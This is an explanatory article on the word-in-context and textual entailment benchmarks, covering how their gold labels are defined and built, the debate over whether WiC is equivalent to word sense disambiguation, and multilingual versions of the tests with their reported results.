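# Word-in-Context and Textual Entailment as Tests of Language Understanding in Language Models

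## What are the two tests, and why were they made?

Word-in-context and textual entailment are two short tests that researchers use to judge whether a computer system understands written language. In a word-in-context item, the system receives two pieces of text that share a word and has to say whether the word has the same meaning in both. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, give this pair, in which the shared word is "board":

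- Room and board.
- He nailed boards across the windows.

The right answer is no. A landlord who offers room and board offers meals, while the boards on the windows are planks.

In a textual entailment item, also called natural language inference (NLI), the system has to say whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Suppose the premise is "Maria sold her car last week and now cycles to work". The hypothesis "Maria used to own a car" follows, because anyone who believes the premise would infer it. "Maria's bicycle was expensive" does not follow, though it may be true, and "Maria has never owned a car" contradicts the premise. Some datasets label the bicycle sentence "neutral" and the last one "contradiction", while others label both "not entailment".

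### A choice that a computer can mark

Both tests measure understanding by asking the system to choose between two or three labels for a pair of texts. A computer can then mark the answers by comparing them with the gold labels, the ones the dataset counts as correct. Wang and colleagues required automatic marking for every task in their collection. They also wanted the scores to agree with human judgments of quality, and some tasks in which the system writes free text did not meet this condition because the usual automatic scores for such text are unreliable.

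Quite different language problems can be recast as entailment. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) did this with two in *GLUE*, an earlier collection of nine language tasks. For question answering, they paired a question with single sentences from a Wikipedia paragraph, and the system had to decide whether each sentence contained the answer. They also converted puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. From "Anna thanked Ruth because she had helped", their method produces the hypotheses "Anna had helped" and "Ruth had helped", and a system that reads the pronoun correctly will accept only the second. A drawback of the format is that systems give a label without reasons, so a lucky guess scores as well as an informed answer.

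### Benchmarks, and two ways of running them

Most systems that researchers test today are language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words by training on very large amounts of text. Developers then adapt them to other uses. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with gold labels and a rule for turning answers into a score. A benchmark's makers normally split the items into three parts. Developers train a system on the training set, use the development set to choose between versions of it, and run the chosen version on the test set only at the end, so that the final score comes from items that did not influence the system.

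A researcher can fine-tune a language model for a benchmark or prompt it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the benchmark's own training set until it produces the right labels. Prompting gives the model a written instruction and leaves the model unchanged. In *WiC is Not WSD*, for instance, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave models two sentences and the word they share, and told them to answer true or false. A prompt may also contain a few solved examples. In *SemBench*, Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues (2026) ran their models both with no examples and with five.

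Whether a model was fine-tuned or prompted affects how to interpret its score. A model fine-tuned on the original word-in-context dataset has trained on more than 5,000 labelled pairs. From them it can learn where the dataset draws the line between one meaning and two, as well as any accidental patterns that correlate with the labels. A prompted model lacks this training, so it may score low partly because it divides meanings more finely than the dataset does. Zhou and colleagues explain many of the errors they saw this way.

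Prompted tests also differ from one another. Zubillaga and colleagues told each model to write a dictionary definition of the word as each sentence uses it, instead of asking the yes-or-no question. They then used a second program to measure how similar the two definitions were, and counted a similarity above 0.5 as "same meaning". Two papers that both report accuracy on word-in-context may therefore have measured different things.

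### From the entailment challenges to WiC

The entailment test came first. In April 2005, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini presented the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge at a workshop in Southampton, under a research network named PASCAL. Their paper in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) starts from the fact that people can express the same meaning in many ways, which many programs have to handle. A program asked what Peugeot manufactures should be able to use a sentence about a politician's visit to the company's car factory, even though that sentence never states that Peugeot makes cars. A program that summarises several news stories has to detect when one sentence already covers another. In 2005, researchers working on each application mostly judged their methods by the effect on that application,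 so they could not easily compare methods across fields and might never hear of useful ones developed in other fields.

The organisers responded with a task that was not tied to any one application. Annotators collected pairs of short texts from seven settings, including question answering, summarisation and machine translation, and labelled by hand whether one text entailed the other. Half the pairs were labelled as entailment. The challenge received 17 submissions.

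Dagan, Glickman and Magnini called their task definition and evaluation methods immature. They also warned that the scores would not directly predict how a system would perform inside a real application, because the annotators had favoured non-trivial pairs and fixed the balance of yes and no answers. The warning also applies to every later benchmark that reuses their pairs. The challenge became a series, and 21 teams took part in the fifth round in 2009. That round, described by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, offered both a two-label and a three-label version of the task.

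The word-in-context test was made to check whether a program's representation of a word reflects what the word means in a particular sentence. Language programs commonly represent a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. Older embeddings had one list per word, so "board" had the same numbers whether it meant meals or a plank. By the late 2010s, several groups had built embeddings that change with the surrounding text, and they needed a way to test whether those changes matched changes in meaning.

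The Stanford Contextual Word Similarity set was the only benchmark for testing whether a system uses a word's context, and *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) showed that it was inadequate. It consists of 2,003 pairs of words, each word in a context, with ratings from ten people of how similar the two words are. The raters agreed only weakly. The correlation was 0.35 between pairs of raters, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation, and 0.52 between one rater and the average of the others. One might take 0.52 as the highest score a system could be expected to reach, yet Word2vec, an older embedding that ignores context, reached 0.65. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a system uses context. Part of the problem was that only 8% of the pairs had the same word on both sides. For the other pairs, a system can do well with general information about the two words.

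Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore built a replacement, the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC), in which both sides of every item contain the same word. A context-blind embedding represents the two occurrences identically, so it should do no better than chance. They also replaced the graded ratings with yes-or-no answers, and took their sentences from the usage examples that dictionaries and similar resources give for each meaning of a word. The paper was formally published in 2019, the date that later work usually gives for the dataset.

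### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combined tasks of this kind into one score. Wang and colleagues wanted to test a general ability. People can apply their understanding of language to almost any task or topic, whereas most systems of 2018 handled a single task and struggled with unfamiliar material. They picked nine existing tasks, including some with little training data so that a system would need to use knowledge from elsewhere to do well. To keep the comparison fair, they used test labels that had never been public for four of the datasets and required anyone who wanted a score to upload answers to a website.

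Four of the nine tasks were framed as entailment. For one of them, RTE, the team combined data from four of the yearly challenges and converted everything to two labels. They also wrote 1,100 entailment items and tagged each with the linguistic feature it involves, such as double negation, to help developers find where a system fails. They thought entailment suited this purpose because it can draw on every skill needed to understand a sentence, from resolving ambiguous grammar to using knowledge of the world.

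By July 2019, about a year after GLUE came out, the best system averaged 88.4, above the 87.1 that the benchmark's makers took as the level of non-expert people, so a team of mostly the same people replaced it with SuperGLUE. They put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals and kept those that met their conditions. A task had to test whether a system can understand and reason about English texts. It had to be beyond the systems of the day but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, which ruled out specialist material such as medical notes. It also needed public training data and a fairly simple format. The team then tried each remaining candidate on people and on a system based on BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and dropped the tasks that people could not do without long training and those on which the system already did well.

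Eight tasks remained, three of which are word-in-context or entailment tests:

| Task | What the system decides | Labels | Training / development / test items | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether a hypothesis follows from a short text | 2 | 2,500 / 278 / 300 | Accuracy |
| CommitmentBank (CB) | Whether a clause inside a text is something its writer or speaker holds true | 3 | 250 / 57 / 250 | Average of accuracy and macro-F1 |
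| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two texts | 2 | 6,000 / 638 / 1,400 | Accuracy |

The sizes come from Wang and colleagues' list for SuperGLUE. Some differ from those in the earlier papers. GLUE has about 3,000 test items for what should be the same RTE data, and WiC's creators count 5,428 training pairs.

CommitmentBank's items look unlike the example about Maria's car. Each premise has a clause inside a larger sentence, and the hypothesis is that clause on its own. In one item, a speaker in a conversation asks whether the other person thinks "we are, setting a trend", and the hypothesis is that they are setting a trend. The gold label is "unknown" because the speaker has only asked. Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right, and macro-F1 is an average over the three labels in which a rare label counts as much as a common one. The team added macro-F1 because neutral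 items are scarce in this dataset.

SuperGLUE's overall score, like GLUE's, is the plain average of the task scores. Where a task has two measures, the team averages those first. It weighted the tasks equally because it had no fair criterion for other weights. CommitmentBank has 250 test items and WiC has 1,400, so one more correct answer on CommitmentBank moves the overall score roughly five times as far as one more on WiC. The three tasks in the table make up three eighths of the total, and a system that is strong on entailment and weak on word meaning can get the same average as one with the opposite profile. Assessing either ability therefore requires the separate task scores.

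### Who still uses them

Both kinds of task are still used in 2026, in English mostly as quick checks on models under study. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses SuperGLUE as a step between plain word prediction and multiple-choice questions that a model must answer from memory, and *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) uses WiC to measure vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues, who include both of WiC's creators, still consider the task a useful diagnostic for large language models, but they built new items for their study because the originals have been public for years and models may have memorised them.

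In smaller languages, the tests often fill a gap in testing for meaning. Belarusian had test sets for tasks such as grammatical tagging but almost none for meaning before *BelarusianGLUE* (Aparovich, Harytskaya and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark has 6,426 word-in-context items based on a dictionary from 1977–1984, and 1,800 entailment pairs that fluent speakers wrote from facts in the Wikidata database.

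Entailment items are fairly easy to translate, because a translator can render both sentences and keep the label. *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak, got its RTE data this way, with a native speaker correcting the translations. But translation can introduce errors. For *ltzGLUE* (2026), a benchmark for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers, Plum, Körner and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.1 to repair a poor machine translation of RTE. A later check flagged nearly 10% of the labels as wrong. The model had often "corrected" deliberate contradictions and false statements, and the team had to restore them by hand.

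Word-in-context items are harder to translate. German has *Kost* for the meals in "room and board" and *Brett* for a plank, so a German version of the pair would no longer contain the same word twice. A team has to write new items from a dictionary of its own language, and some teams have no dictionary they can use. Perović and Mihajlov (2026), in *Serbian SuperGLUE*, translated RTE and CommitmentBank but left out WiC because they knew of no publicly available Serbian lexicon. Some other languages have dictionaries, but these lack example sentences or have licences that forbid reuse. Zubillaga and colleagues designed SemBench for such cases, and it needs only a dictionary's definitions. A model writes an example sentence for one meaning of a word, then writes a definition from that sentence. It passes if the new definition is closer to the original than to the definition of another meaning.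 SemBench's ranking of models matched the WiC ranking closely in English (correlation 0.93) and less closely in Spanish (0.77).

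## What decides whether a word has "the same meaning" twice?

The gold labels in a word-in-context test come from dictionaries, so teams without a usable dictionary struggle to build such a test. In the original English dataset, two uses of a word count as having the same meaning if dictionary writers put both example sentences under one sense.

### How the pairs came about

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took their sentences from three resources. WordNet, an English database that defines each sense of a word, often with an example sentence, and links it to related senses, supplied 23,949 examples. Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, supplied 10,564, and VerbNet, a database of verbs, supplied 636. The three resources divide words into senses differently, so the researchers used BabelNet, a network that links entries across dictionaries, to match Wiktionary and VerbNet senses to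 WordNet senses.

They then paired sentences that both contained the word itself, labeling a pair True if the sentences were examples of the same sense and False if they were examples of different senses. They set aside 1,600 pairs for the test set and 800 for the development set, allowing at most three pairs per word and using no sentence twice. These limits spread the pairs over many words, so a system gains little from knowing a few of them well. Leftover pairs that shared no sentence with the other two sets became the training set. Each set is half True and half False.

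The creators corrected errors and removed unclear pairs, leaving 5,428 training, 638 development and 1,400 test pairs. The test set covers 1,184 different nouns and verbs, only 36% of which are also target words in training. Some early results come from a different set of pairs. Garí Soler, Apidianaki and Allauzen (2019), in *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes*, used version 0.1, which had 7,618 training, 702 development and 1,366 test pairs.

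### Why the creators removed close senses

WordNet divides meanings very finely. It has more than 40 senses for the verb "run", including "move fast", "travel rapidly" and "run with the ball". If Word-in-Context had used these senses unchanged, a sentence about a jogger and one about a footballer carrying the ball would have made a False pair, although many competent speakers would call the meaning the same. A coarser grouping from the University of Colorado sorts 40 of WordNet's senses of "run" into twelve groups, with a thirteenth for phrases such as "run into". One group covers running ten miles, running to the store and running with the ball. Another covers running a relief operation, running a dishwasher and running a bath.

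Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados did not regroup the senses by hand. They applied an automatic rule with two parts:

- They removed a pair if WordNet links its two senses directly, or if they are "sister" senses, which fall under the same broader concept.
- They removed a pair if its two senses belong to the same "supersense", one of 44 broad categories such as animal, food or shape.

Since a True pair has only one sense, the rule affects only False pairs. It removed many doubtful items. People matched the gold label on 80% of the pairs that stayed and on 57% of a sample of the removed pairs. But the rule can also remove pairs whose senses any speaker would separate, such as a pen for writing and a pen for pigs, because both are classed as man-made objects. A high score on WiC is therefore evidence that a system separates fairly distant senses, but little evidence that it makes WordNet's finest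 distinctions.

### Two items and the decisions behind them

One item for "window" pairs "The expanded window will give us time to catch the thieves" with a sentence about a two-hour window of clear weather for finishing work on a lawn. The label is True because both sentences illustrate the same sense, a period of time that suits some purpose. A lexicographer could reasonably have split this into two senses, one for time that somebody allows or extends and one for a spell of good conditions. The pair would then have been labeled False, or the pruning rule would have removed it.

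The item for "bed" pairs "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" with a sentence about a glass of water that the speaker keeps next to the bed at night. The label is False. Wiktionary lists the bottom of a body of water and the piece of furniture as separate senses. Few readers would object, but both beds are places where things lie. Wiktionary also has a third sense, a flat surface or layer on which something rests, as in a bed of lettuce, and its editors could have put river beds there.

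Some items are harder to judge. Garí Soler and colleagues quote one that pairs "Stream of consciousness" with "Two streams of development run through American history". The correct answer is that "stream" has different meanings in the two texts, but both uses are figurative, and a reader who has not seen the dictionary entry has little basis for telling them apart.

Test-takers, whether people or models, don't see that entry. They get two short texts, about eight words each on average, without definitions or the number of senses the word has. When Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had people label a sample, they explained the task by asking whether the two uses would belong to the same dictionary entry. Test-takers therefore have to understand both texts and guess how finely the lexicographers divided the word's meanings. Someone who understands both texts perfectly can still give the "wrong"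 answer by dividing the meanings differently.

Many of the answers can be looked up in a dictionary. Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, searched WordNet for the test sentences and found the word's sense in both sentences for about half the items. By using those senses and guessing the rest at random, they got 76.1% right, compared with 72.1% for the best language system they knew of at the time.

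### The older task with a list of senses

In an older task, word sense disambiguation (WSD), a system chooses a word's sense from a list. Given "She can book a flight" and the senses of "book", for example, it has to choose "to arrange in advance" over "a written work". The list is a drawback for testing language models in general, because an ordinary language model has no built-in connection to WordNet's numbered senses and needs extra components before it can be tested. WiC still tests word meaning but doesn't show the model the list.

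Researchers disagree about whether this makes WiC a new task or another form of the old one. Hauer and Kondrak argue that the two are equivalent, using a third task, target sense verification (TSV), to connect them. In TSV, the system sees one sentence and one sense and determines whether they match. For example, a poster from the Semantic Web Company pairs "Smoking is permitted" with the definition "the act of smoking tobacco or other substances", and the correct answer is True. The poster recommends TSV for companies, which often care about one sense of a term and have no complete list of the others.

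Write C for a sentence, w for the word and s for a sense. Then WSD(C, w) is the sense of w in C. TSV(C, w, s) is True if that sense is s, and WiC(C₁, C₂, w) is True if w has the same meaning in both sentences. Hauer and Kondrak show how a program that solves any one of these can solve the others:

1. **WiC by way of WSD.** Find the sense of w in each sentence separately and answer True if they are the same: WiC(C₁, C₂, w) is True exactly when WSD(C₁, w) = WSD(C₂, w).
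2. **WSD by way of TSV.** Go through the list and ask about each sense in turn. The answer is the sense for which TSV(C, w, s) is True.
3. **TSV by way of WiC.** Take a sentence Cₛ that clearly uses w in sense s, and ask whether w means the same in C and Cₛ.

The last two steps together solve WSD with a WiC program. They require a suitable example sentence for every sense and assume that a word in a sentence has exactly one sense. Hauer and Kondrak support this assumption by noting that 99.7% of the annotated words in SemCor, a standard collection of text with sense labels, are labelled with only one sense.

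Hauer and Kondrak's argument depends most on what they call the sense-meaning hypothesis, which holds that two uses of a word share a meaning exactly when the inventory (for them, WordNet) puts both under one sense. They could not test this on the original WiC, because its labels come from WordNet and so cannot contradict the hypothesis. Instead, they ran three tests on the English part of a 2021 dataset whose annotators had consulted other dictionaries.

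- **Solving WiC with a WSD system.** Their system, ESCHER, picks the right sense about 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets both words right in 64.2% of same-meaning pairs, and in another 1.1% it makes the same mistake twice and still answers True. On different-meaning pairs it wrongly answers True about 9.3% of the time. The average over both kinds of pair is about 78% correct. The measured accuracy was 78.5%, on 975 pairs.
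- **Solving WSD with a WiC system.** The WiC system was right on 88% of pairs, and the words in the WSD test had 8.5 senses on average. Hauer and Kondrak estimated that it would get every comparison for a word right 0.88^8.5 of the time, or 34%. It chose the correct sense in 47.9% of 455 cases.
- **Labelling by hand.** They assigned WordNet senses to 60 random pairs without looking at the gold labels. In 55 the labels fitted the hypothesis.

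The first result is good evidence that WordNet's senses and the annotators' judgments mostly agree. The second is weaker because 34% is a low threshold, and the program only had to give the correct sense the highest score, even if it got some comparisons wrong. It accepted exactly one sense, as the theory requires, in only 48 of 455 cases.

The five exceptions among the 60 pairs show how hard the hypothesis is to refute. Hauer and Kondrak attribute two to errors in splitting text into words and two to senses missing from WordNet, such as a whale breaching. In the fifth, the annotators had judged that "campaign" has the same meaning in an election campaign and a campaign to change people's behaviour. Hauer and Kondrak call this a labelling error because the Oxford English Dictionary separates the two. By that standard, a counterexample can be dismissed whenever a dictionary separates the two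 uses, and large dictionaries divide most common words into several senses.

Senses on a list are all-or-nothing, so if use A shares a sense with B, and B with C, then A shares it with C. Human judgments of meaning may not work this way. Small shifts can lead from running a race to running a bath without a step at which everyone sees a new meaning, which is why some researchers collect graded ratings instead. The equivalence of WiC and WSD follows if one accepts the hypothesis, but someone who thinks that speakers recognise sameness of meaning without a fixed list has no reason to accept that hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues reject the equivalence in the title of their 2026 paper, *WiC is Not WSD*.

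### Training on one task and testing on the other

A proof that one task reduces to another applies to perfect programs. Whether an imperfect model that has learned one task can do the other has to be tested, and Mujko and Schlechtweg (2026) did so in English in *Insights from Transfer Learning Experiments with Word-in-Context and Word Sense Disambiguation Models*. For both tasks, they used a model design that turns a text with a marked target word into an embedding and measures how similar two embeddings are. For WiC, the model compares the two sentences and answers "same" if their similarity is above a cut-off set on development data. For WSD, it compares the sentence with each definition and picks the closest.

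They trained versions of the model on WiC pairs, on about 200,000 WSD examples, or on both. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. In each WiC column, the WiC training and test pairs come from the same dataset. XL-Lexeme is a larger set of WiC pairs.

| Training data | Original WiC | 2021 dataset | XL-Lexeme | WSD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC pairs only | 68.1 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 47.2–47.7 |
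| WSD examples only | 69.3 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| Both | 71.4 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 66.3–66.9 |
| Neither | 52.9 | 65.3 | 58.5 | 30.9 |

Training on either WiC or WSD helps with the other. A model trained only on WiC pairs chose the right definition 47% of the time, against 26% for random choice, although its training contained no definitions. The transfer is stronger from WSD to WiC. On the original WiC, the model trained only on WSD beat the one trained on WiC. Mujko and Schlechtweg's explanation is that a definition ties a word to an explicit meaning, while a WiC pair shows only whether two uses have the same meaning.

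The explanation is plausible, but the WSD training set was nearly 40 times as large as the original WiC's, so their design cannot rule out that the extra data produced the lead. The lead on the original WiC is also only 1.2 points, or about 17 of 1,400 items, which could be chance, and the model trained on WiC pairs won on the other two datasets. *OYXOY* (2023), a set of language tests for Modern Greek, provides some independent support for the explanation. There, a model trained to select senses, with no adjustment to its cut-off, did better on WiC than a model trained on WiC.

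### Other languages and hand-checked items

*XL-WiC* (Raganato, Pasini and colleagues, 2020) extended the original method to twelve more languages. For nine of them, including Bulgarian, Japanese and Korean, it used versions of WordNet and the same pruning rule. A Japanese pair shows what the rule is for. One sentence is about growing companies that need bold leaders, and the other is about investing in big, stable companies. The Japanese WordNet gives "company" a different sense in each, "an organization created for business ventures" and "an institution created to conduct business", so without pruning the gold label would have been False.

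XL-WiC took its French, German and Italian examples from Wiktionary, whose entries lack the links between senses that the rule depends on, so the close calls stayed in. The Farsi WordNet has only one example for each set of synonyms, too few to make True pairs automatically, so an annotator sorted the sentences by hand and aimed for distinctions that people find clear. Native speakers matched the Farsi labels on 97% of a sample, against 74% to 87% for the other languages checked. Accuracy on XL-WiC thus covers tests that draw the line between meanings in three ways.

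The 2021 dataset that Hauer and Kondrak used comes from *SemEval-2021 Task 2* (Martelli, Kalach and colleagues, 2021), a competition covering Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Russian. People chose the sentences from United Nations documents and Wikipedia, and eight annotators worked on them for about six months, looking words up in several dictionaries. The dataset includes adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns and verbs. A pair was labelled True only if the same dictionary definition fitted both uses. In a check on 500 English pairs, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.968, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

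That is far above the 80% agreement between the original WiC's two annotators, who had no dictionary. Part of the gain must come from the shared rule, and part from choosing sentences that made the meaning clear. English systems also scored much higher on this dataset, up to 93.3%.

Some items in the competition paired an English sentence with one in another language. For example, one English sentence is about solar light, and its Russian partner contains a phrase that translates "in the light of". The system has to decide whether the two expressions have the same meaning without a shared word to compare. Even within one language, the annotators had to settle what counts as the same word. Arabic writing usually omits short vowels, so the letters b-r-d can stand for "cold", "garment" or "hail". Martelli and colleagues left the sentences as they were and gave the target word with its vowels.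 In *SenWiCh*, Goworek, Karlcut and colleagues (2025) later used a partly automatic method to label word senses, and released the labelled sentences for nine languages that have few such resources.

Vázquez Abuín and Garcia (2025), in *WiC Evaluation in Galician and Spanish*, measured how hand-checking the test data affects a model's score. They started with existing datasets built in the same way as the original WiC, which included some machine-translated Galician sentences. An expert labelled 950 Galician and 650 Spanish test pairs without a dictionary and matched the gold labels on 71% and 68% of them, respectively. Vázquez Abuín and Garcia kept only the pairs where the expert agreed with the gold label, 450 in Galician and 370 in Spanish. For a third test set, two experts wrote new sentences for 50 of the original items in each language, using the target word in the same sense as in the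 old sentences. After another check, 172 Galician and 174 Spanish pairs remained.

The models were four per language, among them Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On top of each, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the original WiC-style data. They also ran a baseline that only measures how similar two texts' representations are and answers "same" above a cut-off. These are the scores, in percent correct:

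| Test set | Galician models | Galician baseline | Spanish models | Spanish baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3–81.4 | 66.4 | 60.4–64.1 | 63.1 |
| Checked by hand | 79.6–84.0 | 72.2 | 61.6–63.2 | 72.2 |
| Newly written | 52.0–56.7 | 75.7 | 51.4–53.7 | 70.9 |

Checking the labels raised every Galician score, by 0.9 to 3.9 points for the models. In Spanish, which had only 200 training pairs, two models rose and two fell slightly. Some rise is to be expected because the check removed the items on which a competent reader disagreed with the label. On the newly written sentences, the models dropped almost to chance (50%), while the baseline largely kept its score.

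Vázquez Abuín and Garcia suggest that the models may have been trained on the old sentences, since WordNet is public, and that the new sentences may be unlike dictionary examples. They also conclude that representations of words in context may not capture fine distinctions of sense. Given the baseline's score, the classifier is a more likely cause. It adds up a weighted score for each of the two words and has no term that compares them. The new sets also recombine the experts' sentences so that each one appears in both a True and a False pair, which makes clues from a single sentence nearly useless.

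This reading fits a follow-up experiment in which the classifier's results improved substantially when the researchers also gave it the similarity between the two representations. If the reading is right, the 80% on the original Galician test came partly from clues in individual words and sentences, which hand-checking the labels did not remove.

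## When does one sentence follow from another?

The gold labels in a word-in-context test come from a dictionary, but there is no such reference work for entailment. A team that builds an entailment dataset has to define "follows", explain the definition to annotators and use their judgments as the gold labels. Logicians had an exact definition long before the first PASCAL challenge, but its organisers chose a looser one, and most later datasets use a similar one.

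### The logical definition and the working definition

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, contrasts this strict definition with the fuzzier one used in entailment datasets.

For the first PASCAL challenge, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini wrote that a premise entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the premise. In the most widely cited wording, from Dagan and three co-authors in 2009, the premise entails the hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. This working definition requires high probability rather than certainty, and it depends on what a typical reader would infer.

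An item from the first challenge shows the difference. The premise describes a gang's part in a May 1993 shootout at Guadalajara's airport that killed a cardinal and six other people, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Logically, the hypothesis does not follow, because the cardinal could have been wounded in the shooting and died in 1994. The organisers considered this possibility but still labelled the item True, since the context implies a death in 1993. They also told annotators to avoid items in which the inference was possible but not clearly very probable.

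Either definition can count a pair as entailment when the other does not. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues tested a series of logical definitions against counterexamples. Three of their pairs appear below, the last one shortened. The pair about orders comes from FraCaS, a set of about 350 inference problems that linguists wrote by hand in the mid-1990s.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows in logic? | Would a typical reader infer it? |
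|---|---|---|---|
| ITEL won more orders than APCOM. | ITEL won some orders. | Yes | Yes |
| There are Algerians in Paris. | There are Algerians in France. | No | Yes |
| Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived. | Some of the passengers died in the crash. | No | Yes |
| Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York. | El Paso is the capital of Texas. | Yes | No |

The Paris pair is not a logical entailment because Paris could come to belong to another country. The sentence about the crash would still be true if everyone had survived, but a writer who knew that would have written "all", so readers conclude that some people died. Linguists call such a conclusion a conversational implicature. The Oswego pair is a logical entailment because its premise contradicts itself, so the premise can never be true while the hypothesis is false.

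In logic, every theorem also follows from its axioms, however long the proof, while textual entailment concerns conclusions that a reader draws without much effort. Yet logical methods can prove very little about ordinary news text. When Johan Bos and Katja Markert, who took part in the first challenge, ran a logical prover on its test items, it found proofs for fewer than 4% of them, and about a quarter of those proofs were wrong. This result does not measure how many items are strict entailments, partly because translating English into logical formulas is very hard. It does show that a purely logical system would have been almost no use on the challenge.

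### Why Reeve's accident does not follow

SuperGLUE's sample item for RTE is a good test of the working definition. The premise cites the Christopher Reeve Foundation for the news that lung cancer has killed Dana Reeve, the actor's 44-year-old widow. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The label is False.

The word "widow" in the premise lets a reader infer that Christopher Reeve had married and had since died. The hypothesis that he had an accident does not follow, because the premise does not mention an accident and a man can leave a widow without having had one. The label False means only that the hypothesis does not follow from this premise. The hypothesis is in fact true, since a fall from a horse in 1995 left the actor paralysed.

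Taken literally, the 2009 wording gives the wrong answer here. Many readers know about Reeve's fall, so after reading the premise they would judge the hypothesis most probably true. Korman and colleagues give a simpler example. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" will accept "I am reading something right now", but the first sentence does not entail the second. They therefore require that the reader infer the hypothesis *from* the premise, and from its meaning rather than its wording. Readers of "All your base are belong to us" will infer from the bad grammar that its writer is not a native English speaker, so this inference does not count as entailment.

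Under the repaired definition, a reader can use background knowledge to get from the premise to the hypothesis, but the hypothesis cannot follow from that knowledge alone. A rough check is whether the reader would believe the hypothesis just as firmly without the premise. Someone who knows about Reeve's fall would, so the premise contributes nothing. By contrast, in an item from the first PASCAL challenge, "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian". A reader has no particular reason to believe the second sentence without the first, but can infer it from the first with a little knowledge about peasants.

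A hypothesis can also be labelled True when it is no longer true in the world. Another item from the challenge has the premise "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague" and the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". The label is True, although Sharon left office in 2006. A system that ignores the premise and answers from its knowledge of the world gets both the Reeve and Sharon items wrong.

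In their final version, Korman and colleagues also change the definition so that a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it, whether or not readers do infer it. The change matters where people commonly make mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people conclude at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Under the 2009 wording, the wrong answer would count as entailed if most readers inferred it. In practice, gold labels still come from what annotators infer, so the stricter wording is more useful for criticising a label than for producing one.

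### Which way entailment runs

Entailment has a direction. The sentence about the peasant entails the one about the civilian, but not the reverse, because the civilian might have been a teacher in some other town. Usually the hypothesis is less specific than the premise, and a reader cannot recover the missing detail from it. Two sentences that entail each other are paraphrases. The PASCAL organisers used this to turn translation into an entailment problem, since a correct machine translation and a good human translation of the same sentence should entail each other.

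In sentences with negation or phrases such as "at most", however, adding detail can preserve truth, while removing it may not. In FraCaS, "At most ten commissioners spend time at home" entails the more detailed hypothesis "At most ten commissioners spend a lot of time at home". The reverse entailment fails, since hundreds of commissioners might spend a little time at home. A program that only checks whether the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise would wrongly accept the reversed pair.

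Korman and colleagues point out two further ways in which textual entailment departs from logic. In logic, adding information to a premise never cancels an entailment, but in textual entailment it can. The conclusion that the cardinal died in 1993 no longer follows once the premise includes a sentence about a funeral for him "a week after he died in hospital in early 1994". Also, in logic, if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. This doesn't always hold for probable inferences, because small doubts add up. If each of three independent steps is 90% certain, the whole chain is only about 73% certain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is too low to count as "most probably true".

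### How much background knowledge should count?

The PASCAL definition assumes common background knowledge but sets no limit on it. Some entailment items require very ordinary knowledge. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey, mentions items that depend on knowing what a snow angel is, or how the presence of a crowd bears on whether somebody is lonely. In *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the later challenges, described the self-contained pairs of the earlier rounds as needing only knowledge of language and of the world, which leaves open how much knowledge of the world a pair can require.

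Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch raised this objection in 2005. As Poliak recounts, they preferred the name "textual inference" because many items require more than entailment in the linguist's sense. Some depend on conversational implicatures, like the one about the crash. Others depend on conventional implicatures, which come with particular words. For example, "Even Tom passed" suggests that people expected Tom to fail. Still others depend on facts about the world. Zaenen and colleagues thought a system must handle textual inference before anyone can claim it understands language, but that such systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world".

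Christopher Manning, a computer scientist and linguist at Stanford, defended a broad version of the task in *Robust Textual Inference*, the abstract of a talk (Manning, 2006). He describes the goal as drawing conclusions from any piece of text as a human would, with whatever common sense that takes. Poliak also cites Manning for the complaint that the task strays too far from what linguists mean by "entailment". The two sides therefore disagreed more about what belongs in the test than about its name.

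The Paris item supports Zaenen and colleagues' position. A system that has not learned that Paris is in France will answer no, even if it has interpreted the premise correctly. If a test mixes such items with items about grammar and word meaning, a low score does not show which ability is missing.

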